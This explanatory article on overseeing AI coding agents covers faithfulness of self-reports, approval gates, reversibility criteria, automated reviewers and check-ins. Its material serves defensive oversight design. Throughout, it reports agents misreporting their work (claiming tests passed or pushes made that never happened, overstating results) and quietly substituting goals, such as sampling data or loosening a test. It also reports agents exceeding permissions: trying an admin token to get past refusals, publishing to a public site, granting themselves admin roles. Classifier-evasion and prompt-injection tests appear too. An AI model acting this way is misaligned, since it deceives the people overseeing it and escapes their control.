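An agent's self-report is often a reviewer's only way of learning that the agent departed from its plan. Across 5,115 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that self-reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this is due to brevity, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report contained four claims, and few developers would want to read about all 59. But a model given only the report scored 0.202 out of 1 when it tried to list the types of action in the trace, and it scored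 no better when the agent had departed from its plan.

The researchers also compared the sequence of actions that each report implied with both the plan and the trace. Overall, reports were no closer to one than to the other. But the further an agent diverged from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan and the less it resembled the trace, with a correlation of 0.55. So a report may be most misleading about the course of the work when the agent has strayed furthest. Some of this correlation could come from the arithmetic, because both scores are calculated from the same plan and trace. It is not evidence of an intention to deceive, and a report can get the outcome right even if it gets the sequence wrong.

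The study's measurement of how many claims lacked support failed. A language model judged whether the trace supported each claim that simple matching rules could not place, and the researchers checked 99 of its judgments by hand. They agreed with the model 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judged 67% of the claims supported, while the researchers judged 36% supported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's result that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The 9.4% figure also relies partly on this model's matching, but the model's leniency could only make that figure too high.

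The hand-checked claims include unsupported reports. One agent reported that all tests passed, but during the session it had searched the test files and never run them. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but the trace contained no push.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, give a more reliable estimate from the same collection. One researcher checked 435 reports against the records and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy", but the health check described the previous version.

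SWE-chat covers only coding, and Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of its sessions. All the sessions come from developers who chose to record their work in public projects. Companies with stricter review may see different rates.

Longer reports won't help much if they stay vague. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed and which risks remained. It answered 52.0% correctly from the agents' reports and 92.7% from the full record. The gap was still 34.8 percentage points after fixes that had passed hidden tests. Two people examined a sample of the missing information and found that the reports had usually mentioned the matter, but without enough detail to answer the question. In the sales job, for example, an agent might write "adjusted the comparison test" when the engineer needs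 to know that the tolerance went from a penny to 2%.

The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly. They had the information but left it out of their reports.

### Which changes should reopen approval

Agents depart from plans often and report it poorly, so a plan should state in advance which changes the agent must bring back to the reviewer before acting on them. Four kinds alter what the reviewer agreed to:

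- a change to the goal, such as settling for 15 minutes instead of 10 or treating estimated totals as good enough;
- a change to the acceptance test, including its tolerance and the data it runs on;
- a change of scope, such as leaving out a region or editing a script that other reports depend on;
- a new or earlier irreversible effect, such as deploying before the comparison or deleting the old job.

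Other changes don't need a new approval. The agent can combine the queries differently, skip the exchange-rate step or run extra tests, and mention the change in the report. If it had to ask about every departure, the engineer would soon be approving requests without reading them.

Under a scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an agent may ask before expanding its task, or propose an expansion without carrying it out. Expanding the task without ever telling the user counts against the agent, but making assumptions about details that no reasonable user would care about does not.

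The harness can enforce part of the plan by blocking edits to the comparison test, edits to files the plan doesn't list, and deployment commands. It can't easily detect a changed goal, because the agent can switch to sampling by editing a query it already has permission to rewrite. To catch that change, the reviewer has to inspect the work or rely on the agent to report it. In the seven projects that *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examines, people approve each feature in stages, but an agent following instructions still carries out almost every control.

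Some agents can also revise their plans during a run. The agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can do so after a test failure, a conflict between software packages or a change of scope. If the revision makes any of the four changes above, the old approval shouldn't cover it.

### Why an approval should name a version

The engineer on the sales job saw two versions of the plan, one with a 2% tolerance and one with a one-penny tolerance. If the record shows only that the engineer approved "the plan", nobody can tell later which tolerance the agent had permission to use. *Guarded Commits* (2026) makes the general point that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify what her approval covered.

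In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter system at their company, MewDesign, which makes an AI design product. Each approval there records who gave it, the action and target, the exact version, the permitted scope, the time, and whether an agent has already used it. Approval of one version of a plan does not authorise the next, and permission to release code to a test environment does not extend to production.

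In one case, a review led to new code after the team had approved and tested an earlier version. The system cancelled the old approval and test evidence, and later rejected automatic checks from an earlier state of the code. Any mismatch was reason to stop, so the system did not have to assess whether the new version was close enough to the old one.

This strictness can cause delays. In the same case, someone replied to a plan with the required approval phrase plus extra text, and the system did not accept it. The agent could not start until an exact reply arrived about two hours later. Pang and colleagues report only one episode in which the system caught an outdated approval, and they had no comparison group, so their study shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

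An approval can also go out of date when the plan stays the same. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a user approves paying an invoice and somebody then blocks the vendor, which should cancel the approval. Interrupted runs carry a similar risk. Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* that the most recent saved state may be an edit that failed its checks, so an agent that resumes from there may build on work that nobody accepted.

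The record also has to identify the approver correctly. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under that rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

Limiting permission to deploy to the exact version of the code that passed the comparison would have blocked deployment in the sales run that had a plan divergence of zero. In that run, the agent's code passed the comparison in step 5, and the agent then added sampling and deployed. Adding sampling would have created a new version with no test result or approval, so the harness could have refused to deploy it without detecting that the goal had changed.

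## Approval gates before consequential steps

A harness that blocks unapproved code from being deployed enforces an approval gate. The reviewer decides just before the action would happen, so the agent doesn't need to have foreseen the action when it wrote its plan.

### How a run pauses and resumes

Suppose the agent on the sales job is ready to deploy. It writes a tool call that would put version 7 of the job into production, and gives as its reason that the comparison test has passed.

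The harness checks each tool call against its rules before executing it. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), deny rules come first and block some actions outright. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and everything else goes to a person. The rules can be simple. The default settings in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reject recursive deletion, pushes to a shared repository and resets that discard uncommitted changes. They allow commands that only read files or show a project's history.

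Deployment is on neither of the engineer's lists, so the harness holds the call and notifies the engineer. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes this as pausing, notifying and resuming. The engineer may take hours to answer, so the harness should save the conversation, the pending call and the state of the files. It can then shut the agent down and restart it from the same point.

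The approval request should show the action, its arguments and the agent's reason. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends a short, clear request that includes the risk, and advises against long logs. It describes how Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands. For a database backup, the explanation mentions that the original database will not change. Such an explanation can be wrong in the same way as a self-report, so the reviewer also needs to see the command itself. On the sales job, the engineer should also see the comparison test's tolerance.

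The reviewer's options depend on the product. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 production systems that ask for approval during a run. ChatGPT Actions offers only allow and deny, while LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit the action's arguments. The engineer could use an edit to send version 7 to a test environment instead of production. The harness then has to tell the model what ran, or the agent will continue as if the new job were live. After a rejection, the harness returns the refusal as the result of the tool call, preferably with the engineer's reason, and the agent can try another approach.

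If the engineer approves, the harness should check that version 7 is still current before it executes the call. If nobody is available to decide, IMDA recommends denying the action by default. A gate that allowed deployments after ten minutes without a reply would offer no protection overnight.

### Why the gate belongs in the harness

A gate in the harness applies the same rule whichever model is running. If the engineer instead writes "ask before deploying" in the agent's instructions, the rule works only if the agent still takes it into account hours later, identifies a particular command as a deployment, and stops. Models differ widely in how well they keep to limits, as OpenAI found when it tested for overreach.

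IMDA prefers system-level controls because an agent may bypass or "forget" a control that exists only in its prompt. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue similarly for personal assistants that handle people's email and files. Such an agent decides its steps as it goes, so they build the checkpoints into the software that runs it rather than leaving them to each application's settings.

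Instructions can still help alongside gates. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when they are wrongly accused of a mistake. Agents often accepted the blame and then damaged work that had been correct. A gate on irreversible actions cut this over-correction by about 72%, although many agents still confessed to errors they hadn't made. A written rule that required new evidence before any rollback made agents better at rejecting the false accusation.

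Many written rules are hard to turn into gates. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in CLAUDE.md files, which developers use to give Claude Code standing instructions. An automated classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls covered 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggested a lower share. A permission rule can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the file contains.

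A gate is also useless if the agent can go around it. *Guarded Commits* gives the example of an agent that merges code into a protected branch. If the agent holds the merge credential, it can call the service directly and skip the approval. Only the component that checks approvals should be able to use that credential.

Agents sometimes look for such a route. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a written rules file with an enforced gate across four coding agents. It found that the agents seldom attempted a forbidden action and that the gate stopped the attempts they made. One agent, which had seven requests for a destructive operation refused, reported trying every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup file. On the sales job, the deployment password should therefore not be in any file the agent can read.

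### Which actions to stop

A gate needs a rule for telling consequential actions from routine ones. Four criteria cover most cases: whether the action is reversible, whether it affects anything outside the agent's workspace, what it costs, and whether the agent has the authority to take it.

#### Reversibility

Reversibility is a matter of degree. *POLAR* (2026) scores an action from 0 to 1 according to how well another action could reverse it:

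- An action with an exact inverse gets its full weight, *w*.
- An action that somebody can only compensate for gets *w* × (1 − loss). If *w* is 1 and a cancelled order incurs a 20% fee, the score is 0.8.
- An action that is reversible only within some limit, such as a cancellation period, gets *w* while the limit holds and 0 afterwards.
- An action that uses something up or has an external side effect gets 0.

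A tool's name is a poor guide to these categories. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility, using rules based partly on a call's arguments. In their experiments with files, code repositories, databases and browsers, recovery depended on whether the system had saved the earlier state and on what had happened since. If an agent overwrites a sales table and shops then record new sales in it, restoring yesterday's copy will erase those sales.

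Waghmare and Sufi could compare their draft classes with the tools' own labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. Their classes are also uncertain, since a reviewer working with AI assistance approved 148 ratings and only 75 matched the published list. A team should therefore check the classification of the few tools that could do serious damage in its own systems and not rely on a general list.

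Some actions can't be classified in advance as reversible or irreversible. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent always needs the user's approval to upload a file, but never to scroll. Clicking a button may or may not be irreversible, so a language model examines each click and decides whether the user must approve it.

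#### Reach, authority and cost

The same command can be routine or harmful depending on where its effects end up. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The agent might have been able to delete the report later, but not any copies people had already made.

Authority covers what the agent may do and how much power a single action carries. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a click is high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation, and that one shell command can affect many files. At Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. Such a grant is easy to revoke, so a rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would have allowed it.

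A step can be consequential because it uses or wastes money, computing time or other people's work. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent features in IMDA's framework, sets a limit on the total bank transfer before each monthly run, and its system blocks anything above the limit. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs. Someone could have restarted the jobs, but the lost computing time would have been expensive.

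### When the agent should ask

Roitman combines several of these criteria in an escalation rule. The agent should ask a person if any of three conditions holds:

> estimated probability of success < threshold, **or** the action is irreversible, **or** its cost > budget

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best threshold from the cost of asking and the cost of an error. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of success. Going ahead without asking has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of an error. Asking is cheaper when its own cost is below that figure, which means when

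> p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If a question takes five minutes of the engineer's time and an error takes 50 minutes to repair, the agent should ask whenever its chance of success is below 90%. If the error would take a 40-hour work week to repair, the threshold rises to 99.8%. These thresholds assume that asking prevents the error. If the reviewer notices only half of all errors, the threshold in the 50-minute case falls to 80%.

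The rule also depends on a good estimate of *p*. With a threshold of 90%, an agent that overestimates its chances by ten percentage points asks only when they are actually below 80%. If they are actually 85%, it goes ahead and loses an average of 7.5 minutes to errors, when asking would have taken five. *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected loss rises as the estimate gets further from the truth in either direction.

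Goal substitution makes this worse. An agent that has decided to sample the transactions may correctly estimate a 99% chance of getting the job under ten minutes, but that isn't the success the engineer meant. The other two conditions are safer because the harness can check them without relying on the agent's confidence.

The rule gives these results for five actions on the sales job, assuming the agent is confident enough in each to clear the threshold. Only the other two conditions then matter.

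| Action | Can anybody undo it? | Reach and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the shop queries in a working copy | Yes, by restoring the earlier file | Stays in the workspace, costs almost nothing | Goes ahead |
| Raise the comparison test's tolerance from a penny to 2% | Yes, by restoring the earlier file | Stays in the workspace, costs almost nothing | Goes ahead |
| Rerun a year of reports on rented servers | The results, but not the spending | £400 against a budget of £100 | Asks |
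| Delete the old job's saved totals | Not without a backup | Other reports may use the totals | Asks |
| Deploy the new version | The code, but not decisions based on wrong figures | Reaches the managers | Asks |

The second result is wrong. Loosening a test takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so the rule lets the agent change the condition the whole job depends on. The engineer also has to make the rule account for the agent's authority, for example by requiring approval for any edit to the test file. Even then, an agent could build a sampled report entirely from harmless edits, and no gate would stop it before deployment.

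The harness can sometimes make an action safe instead of asking for approval. If it copies the saved totals to a protected location first, the deletion becomes reversible and can go ahead. This is often better than an approval prompt, because a backup works even when the engineer is busy.

IMDA advises considering what an action sets off, such as a contract or a sale, when deciding whether it is reversible. By that standard, deploying a report that managers use to order stock is irreversible, even if the code can be rolled back.

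### What selectivity saves

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of the 355,942 tool calls (0.3%) in SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions behind the divergence figures, matched a pattern for irreversible commands. At that rate, a harness that asked for approval only before those commands would interrupt the user about once in every five sessions of median length (59 calls). A harness that asked before every call would interrupt 59 times in each session.

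The patterns covered only forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletions. They missed deployments, payments, messages and changes to access rights, so a sensible gate would stop more than 0.3% of calls. Some of the commands they matched were probably harmless, such as deleting a temporary folder. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, the developer would see about two prompts in a session.

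Fewer approval prompts need not mean less protection if actions are classified well. Waghmare and Sufi applied their guard to 2,158 recorded runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The guard would have stopped that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have stopped it in 18. Across 1,209 benign runs, the guard added nine approvals, or about one in every 134 runs. The test covered few attacks, and the people who ran it also wrote the rules, so the guard could do worse against other kinds of attack.

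Work outside coding may need far more approvals. Dayos, a company whose IT support agent appears in IMDA's framework, scores each type of support request on how severe and how reversible a mistake would be, and on whether human review is feasible. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as corrections to how two systems exchange data, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

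Dayos reviews a sample of the automatic cases every two weeks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists review after execution as an alternative to approval before it. Later review suits the password resets because the company can still correct them, but it would be too late for a deployment.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer can check every action and leave only a few for people to decide. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Permission rules still apply first, though the harness sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code. A classifier model then checks the action. According to InfoQ (2026), a fast filter handles most calls and sends only doubtful ones to a slower, more thorough check.

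Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It gets more context than the text of a command. It receives the repository's current status before a reset that could discard uncommitted changes, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before a push.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This limit matters because an agent that is blocked repeatedly may be searching for a version of the same action that will pass. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. Users who want to take one of these actions have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

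According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan as of 12 November 2026. Sessions that developers start from their own programs still begin in manual mode. So in most interactive sessions, users no longer see each command unless they have chosen a different mode.

### How automated and human reviewers compare

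Anthropic published its evidence for the change in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run, even if the tester approved it.

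The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

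The experiment is good evidence that people routinely miss dangerous commands among many safe ones, but weaker evidence about how an engineer would handle a single request to deploy. The testers weren't protecting their own projects and had nothing to lose, and most had no reason to expect that any particular prompt mattered. The comparison also counts only missed dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's post doesn't include how often auto mode blocks safe commands. The nearest figure comes from a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

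Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and separately graded how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

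These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Users also chose their own modes. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, the manual sessions would contain more harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. The difference is consistent with the experiment, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the reduction.

Outside organisations ran some of the other tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in a web page or other material the agent reads. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of the newest Claude models succeeded. With every check switched off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against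 Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection in that test came from the models rather than the reviewer.

Anthropic was testing a product it sells to justify making it the default, and it commissioned the outside work. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer writing on his blog the day after the announcement, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions. But he objects that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. For example, a software package's instructions might tell an agent to download some files before running the tests. If the download tool secretly sends out all the data it can find, he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could detect it, because the command looks like ordinary preparation.

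Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This protects against mistakes that no reviewer recognises, but it is inconvenient. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but demanding to maintain, since each new capability needs its own configuration. In the sales job, an agent with no access to production can't cause damage there, but somebody else then has to deploy the report.

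The engineer can combine the two approaches by giving the agent a copy of the data and no deployment password, letting an automated reviewer handle routine commands, and deploying the job by hand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Official guidance on what needs approval

Singapore has published unusually specific guidance on agents. As MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records, the government introduced its framework in January 2026. IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. It recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

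- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or creating a liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work;
- actions that the user has chosen to control, such as purchases above a certain amount.

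The escalation rule can usefully cover unusual behaviour too. If the agent on the sales job opened the payroll database, the action would be reversible and free but unrelated to the task. The harness could stop it even if the reason for it were unknown.

The framework also recommends matching the form of approval to the decision. A reviewer can accept or reject access to a database, but may need to edit a plan. A high-risk action can require a written justification. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts until the session ends, while permission for a shell command can last for the whole project. CodeBuddy requests approval again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

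IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change actions and how quickly they respond. It treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but, as with plans, the rate alone doesn't measure how likely reviewers are to catch a faulty request. A company could measure this directly by planting a few harmless test requests with known faults, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

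Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out more general duties for systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent speeding up a sales report would not normally count. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, watching for over-reliance on them, overriding their output and stopping them. The article contains no general list of actions that need approval, but when certain systems identify people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

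## Check-ins and questions during the run

An agent can work for hours on a report built from sampled data without triggering an approval gate. A check-in lets the reviewer see the work during that time.

### What starts a check-in

A timer, a completed milestone, a condition such as repeated failure, or a question from the agent can trigger a check-in. Each time, the harness pauses the run and notifies the reviewer, as it does at an approval gate. It also needs a rule for what the agent may do while it waits. On the sales job, the agent could keep measuring query times while the engineer is at lunch, as long as it doesn't build on the change under review.

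Timed check-ins are the simplest to provide, because the harness only has to count minutes or tool calls and let the current call finish. Stopping halfway through a write to the sales table could leave old and new totals mixed together. The agent can't influence when a timed check-in comes, which is useful if its judgement is in doubt. But the timing doesn't depend on the agent's progress, so a review may come five minutes before the first result is ready.

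The harness needs a way to test whether the agent has reached a milestone. A step marked complete in the plan is weak evidence if the agent marked it. The harness can independently check a milestone like "the first rewritten query returns last Tuesday's totals to the penny", but not one like "queries optimised". An agent that gets stuck never reaches its next milestone, so a team that uses milestones should also set a timer.

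With a trigger, the harness measures something during the run and compares it with a limit, such as three failures of the same test, £50 of spending, or any edit to a file outside the plan. Some developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) already did this informally, treating an unusually long run or conversation as a sign that the agent had drifted. One had seen agents start doing things nobody had asked for after 30 minutes to an hour.

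Limits like these detect signs of trouble, but goal substitution often removes those signs. Suppose the exact rewrite of the sales job keeps taking 14 minutes and the agent switches to sampling. The failures end and the job finishes in six minutes. The harness should therefore also start a check-in when a result is suspiciously good, for example when running time drops sharply right after a series of failures.

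To ask questions, the agent needs a tool that sends the user a message and pauses the run until the user answers. As at an approval gate, the harness should not treat silence as permission. The agent must also recognize when it has something to ask, which no harness can ensure.

The user can also decide when to stop the agent. To support this, the harness has to display the work as it happens, accept a stop command even during a long tool call, and keep what the agent has finished so that the user can correct it without starting again. But developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent mid-run was inefficient and unreliable. One developer had found that the agent didn't get back on track, and so would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

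### How often users interrupt and agents ask

The largest study of these habits is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. At that time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

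The first pair of figures counts sessions and the second counts turns, so 9% and 40% are not comparable. If turns were independent, a 5% chance of interruption per turn would give a 40% chance of at least one interruption in a ten-turn session, and a 9% chance would give 61%. The two trends also come from separate measurements, so they don't show whether the people who approve everything are the same people who interrupt.

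Anthropic interprets the trends as experienced users shifting from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but there are other explanations, several of which Anthropic acknowledges. Someone who approves each action can object at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who dislike working this way may also give up long before their 750th session. The number of interruptions also doesn't show whether they came at the right moment.

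Among Anthropic staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So interventions can also become rarer as the agent improves and people get used to it.

Most of this activity took place in short exchanges. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile exceeded 45 minutes only in January 2026. The figures mostly describe people who stay with an agent while it works, so they are weak evidence about an engineer who comes back to a four-hour run.

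Anthropic studied a sample of 500,000 sessions and found that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that plan mode may have affected how often the agent asked.

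The study also used Claude to sort the reasons for stopping. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
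| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were explicitly about what the user wanted, but a choice between approaches can also involve the goal. If the agent on the sales job offered the engineer an exact rewrite or a faster one that samples the data, it would be asking about both method and goal.

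Complex work also seems to get less human attention. Among tool calls that other companies' software made through Anthropic's public API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

### What a check-in should show

A reviewer who comes back to a run has to work out what happened. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose runs lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble recovering what the agent had decided and why, and most needed at least an hour to make sense of a run. A useful check-in spares the reviewer much of that work by putting five things on one screen.

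The check-in should begin with the goal as the user first stated it. The harness should copy the original request word for word, because a model's paraphrase may already state a different goal. One researcher in the *Atlas* interviews kept a file of research objectives and had the agent consult it at every review. Users do change their minds during a run, so the check-in should list their amendments below the original request to keep them distinct from the agent's own changes.

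The next item in a check-in is the list of changes since the last one. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to reread all the code after each fix, because the agent might have altered something elsewhere. A list that the harness generates from the files saves them much of that rereading.

The reviewer also needs evidence to inspect, such as the changed code, the test output or a sample of the results. The agent's description is a poor substitute because self-reports leave out most of what happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who read in an agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

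The fourth item is the decisions the agent made on its own, including the options it ruled out. Suh and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends a night studying why a prompting technique works on some tests and not others. It narrows six families of models to two and adopts a scoring rule that throws out partly correct answers. The researcher can't interpret the findings without knowing about both choices, and neither is obvious from the reports.

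The last item is the next step, so that the reviewer can prevent it. On the sales job, a check-in after the drop in running time might look like this:

Suppose an agent is asked to get the nightly sales report under 10 minutes without changing any of the figures, then deploy it to production. It checks in after 2 hours 10 minutes because one change cut the job's running time from 14 minutes to 6. The agent restates the request and reports that, in the past hour, it changed the shop query to read one transaction in 20 and multiply the totals by 20. It also reports that it accepted estimated shop totals without asking, because regional totals stay within 0.5%. It attaches the code change, the timing log, the old and new totals for three small shops, and the comparison test, which last ran 35 minutes ago, before this change. For shop 212, the total rose from £1,840 to £2,260. The agent gives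 its next step as requesting approval to deploy, and the run waits for a reply.

The engineer can see the problem in seconds, because the request forbids any change to the figures and the next lines show one. A real agent may be less candid and write only "optimised the shop query". The figures for shop 212 would still reveal the sampling, as long as the harness chose the shops and made the comparison. The harness can fill in every part of this check-in except the agent's decisions and its next step.

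### How well people review an agent's work

A good layout doesn't guarantee a good review. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The studies used Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that asks for approval before irreversible actions.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could edit the plans, take over the browser and talk to the agent. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at adding a pizza to a cart, 5 of 10 at collecting tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 at comparing aquarium tickets with annual passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

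The aquarium task is a small version of the sales job. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. On the recipe task, one participant noticed that the agent had found five of the six relevant recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". Reviewers, like agents, can lower the goal. That may be reasonable with recipes, but it is less so for an engineer reviewing figures for other people.

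The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Display | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Written summary linked to screenshots | 52% | 390 seconds |
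| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. That helps explain the flowchart's poor result, since a flowchart shows the steps but not how well the agent carried them out. A flowchart of the sales job could list "rewrite queries, compare results, deploy" whether or not the figures were estimates. The checklist instead directs attention to the requirements the result has to meet. However, each percentage comes from only 23 judgements, and each display was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

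For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace, with links from each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of displays and tasks and set a soft limit of five minutes per task.

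Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (about 54%) with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display helped people find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

Confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, more than accuracy did. It rose most, from 3.6 to 4.8, when participants accepted a wrong answer. The checklist probably contributed, because it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed in its trace to have met, even when the claim was false. On the sales job, a green tick beside "figures unchanged" would be worse than no tick if it came from the agent's own account.

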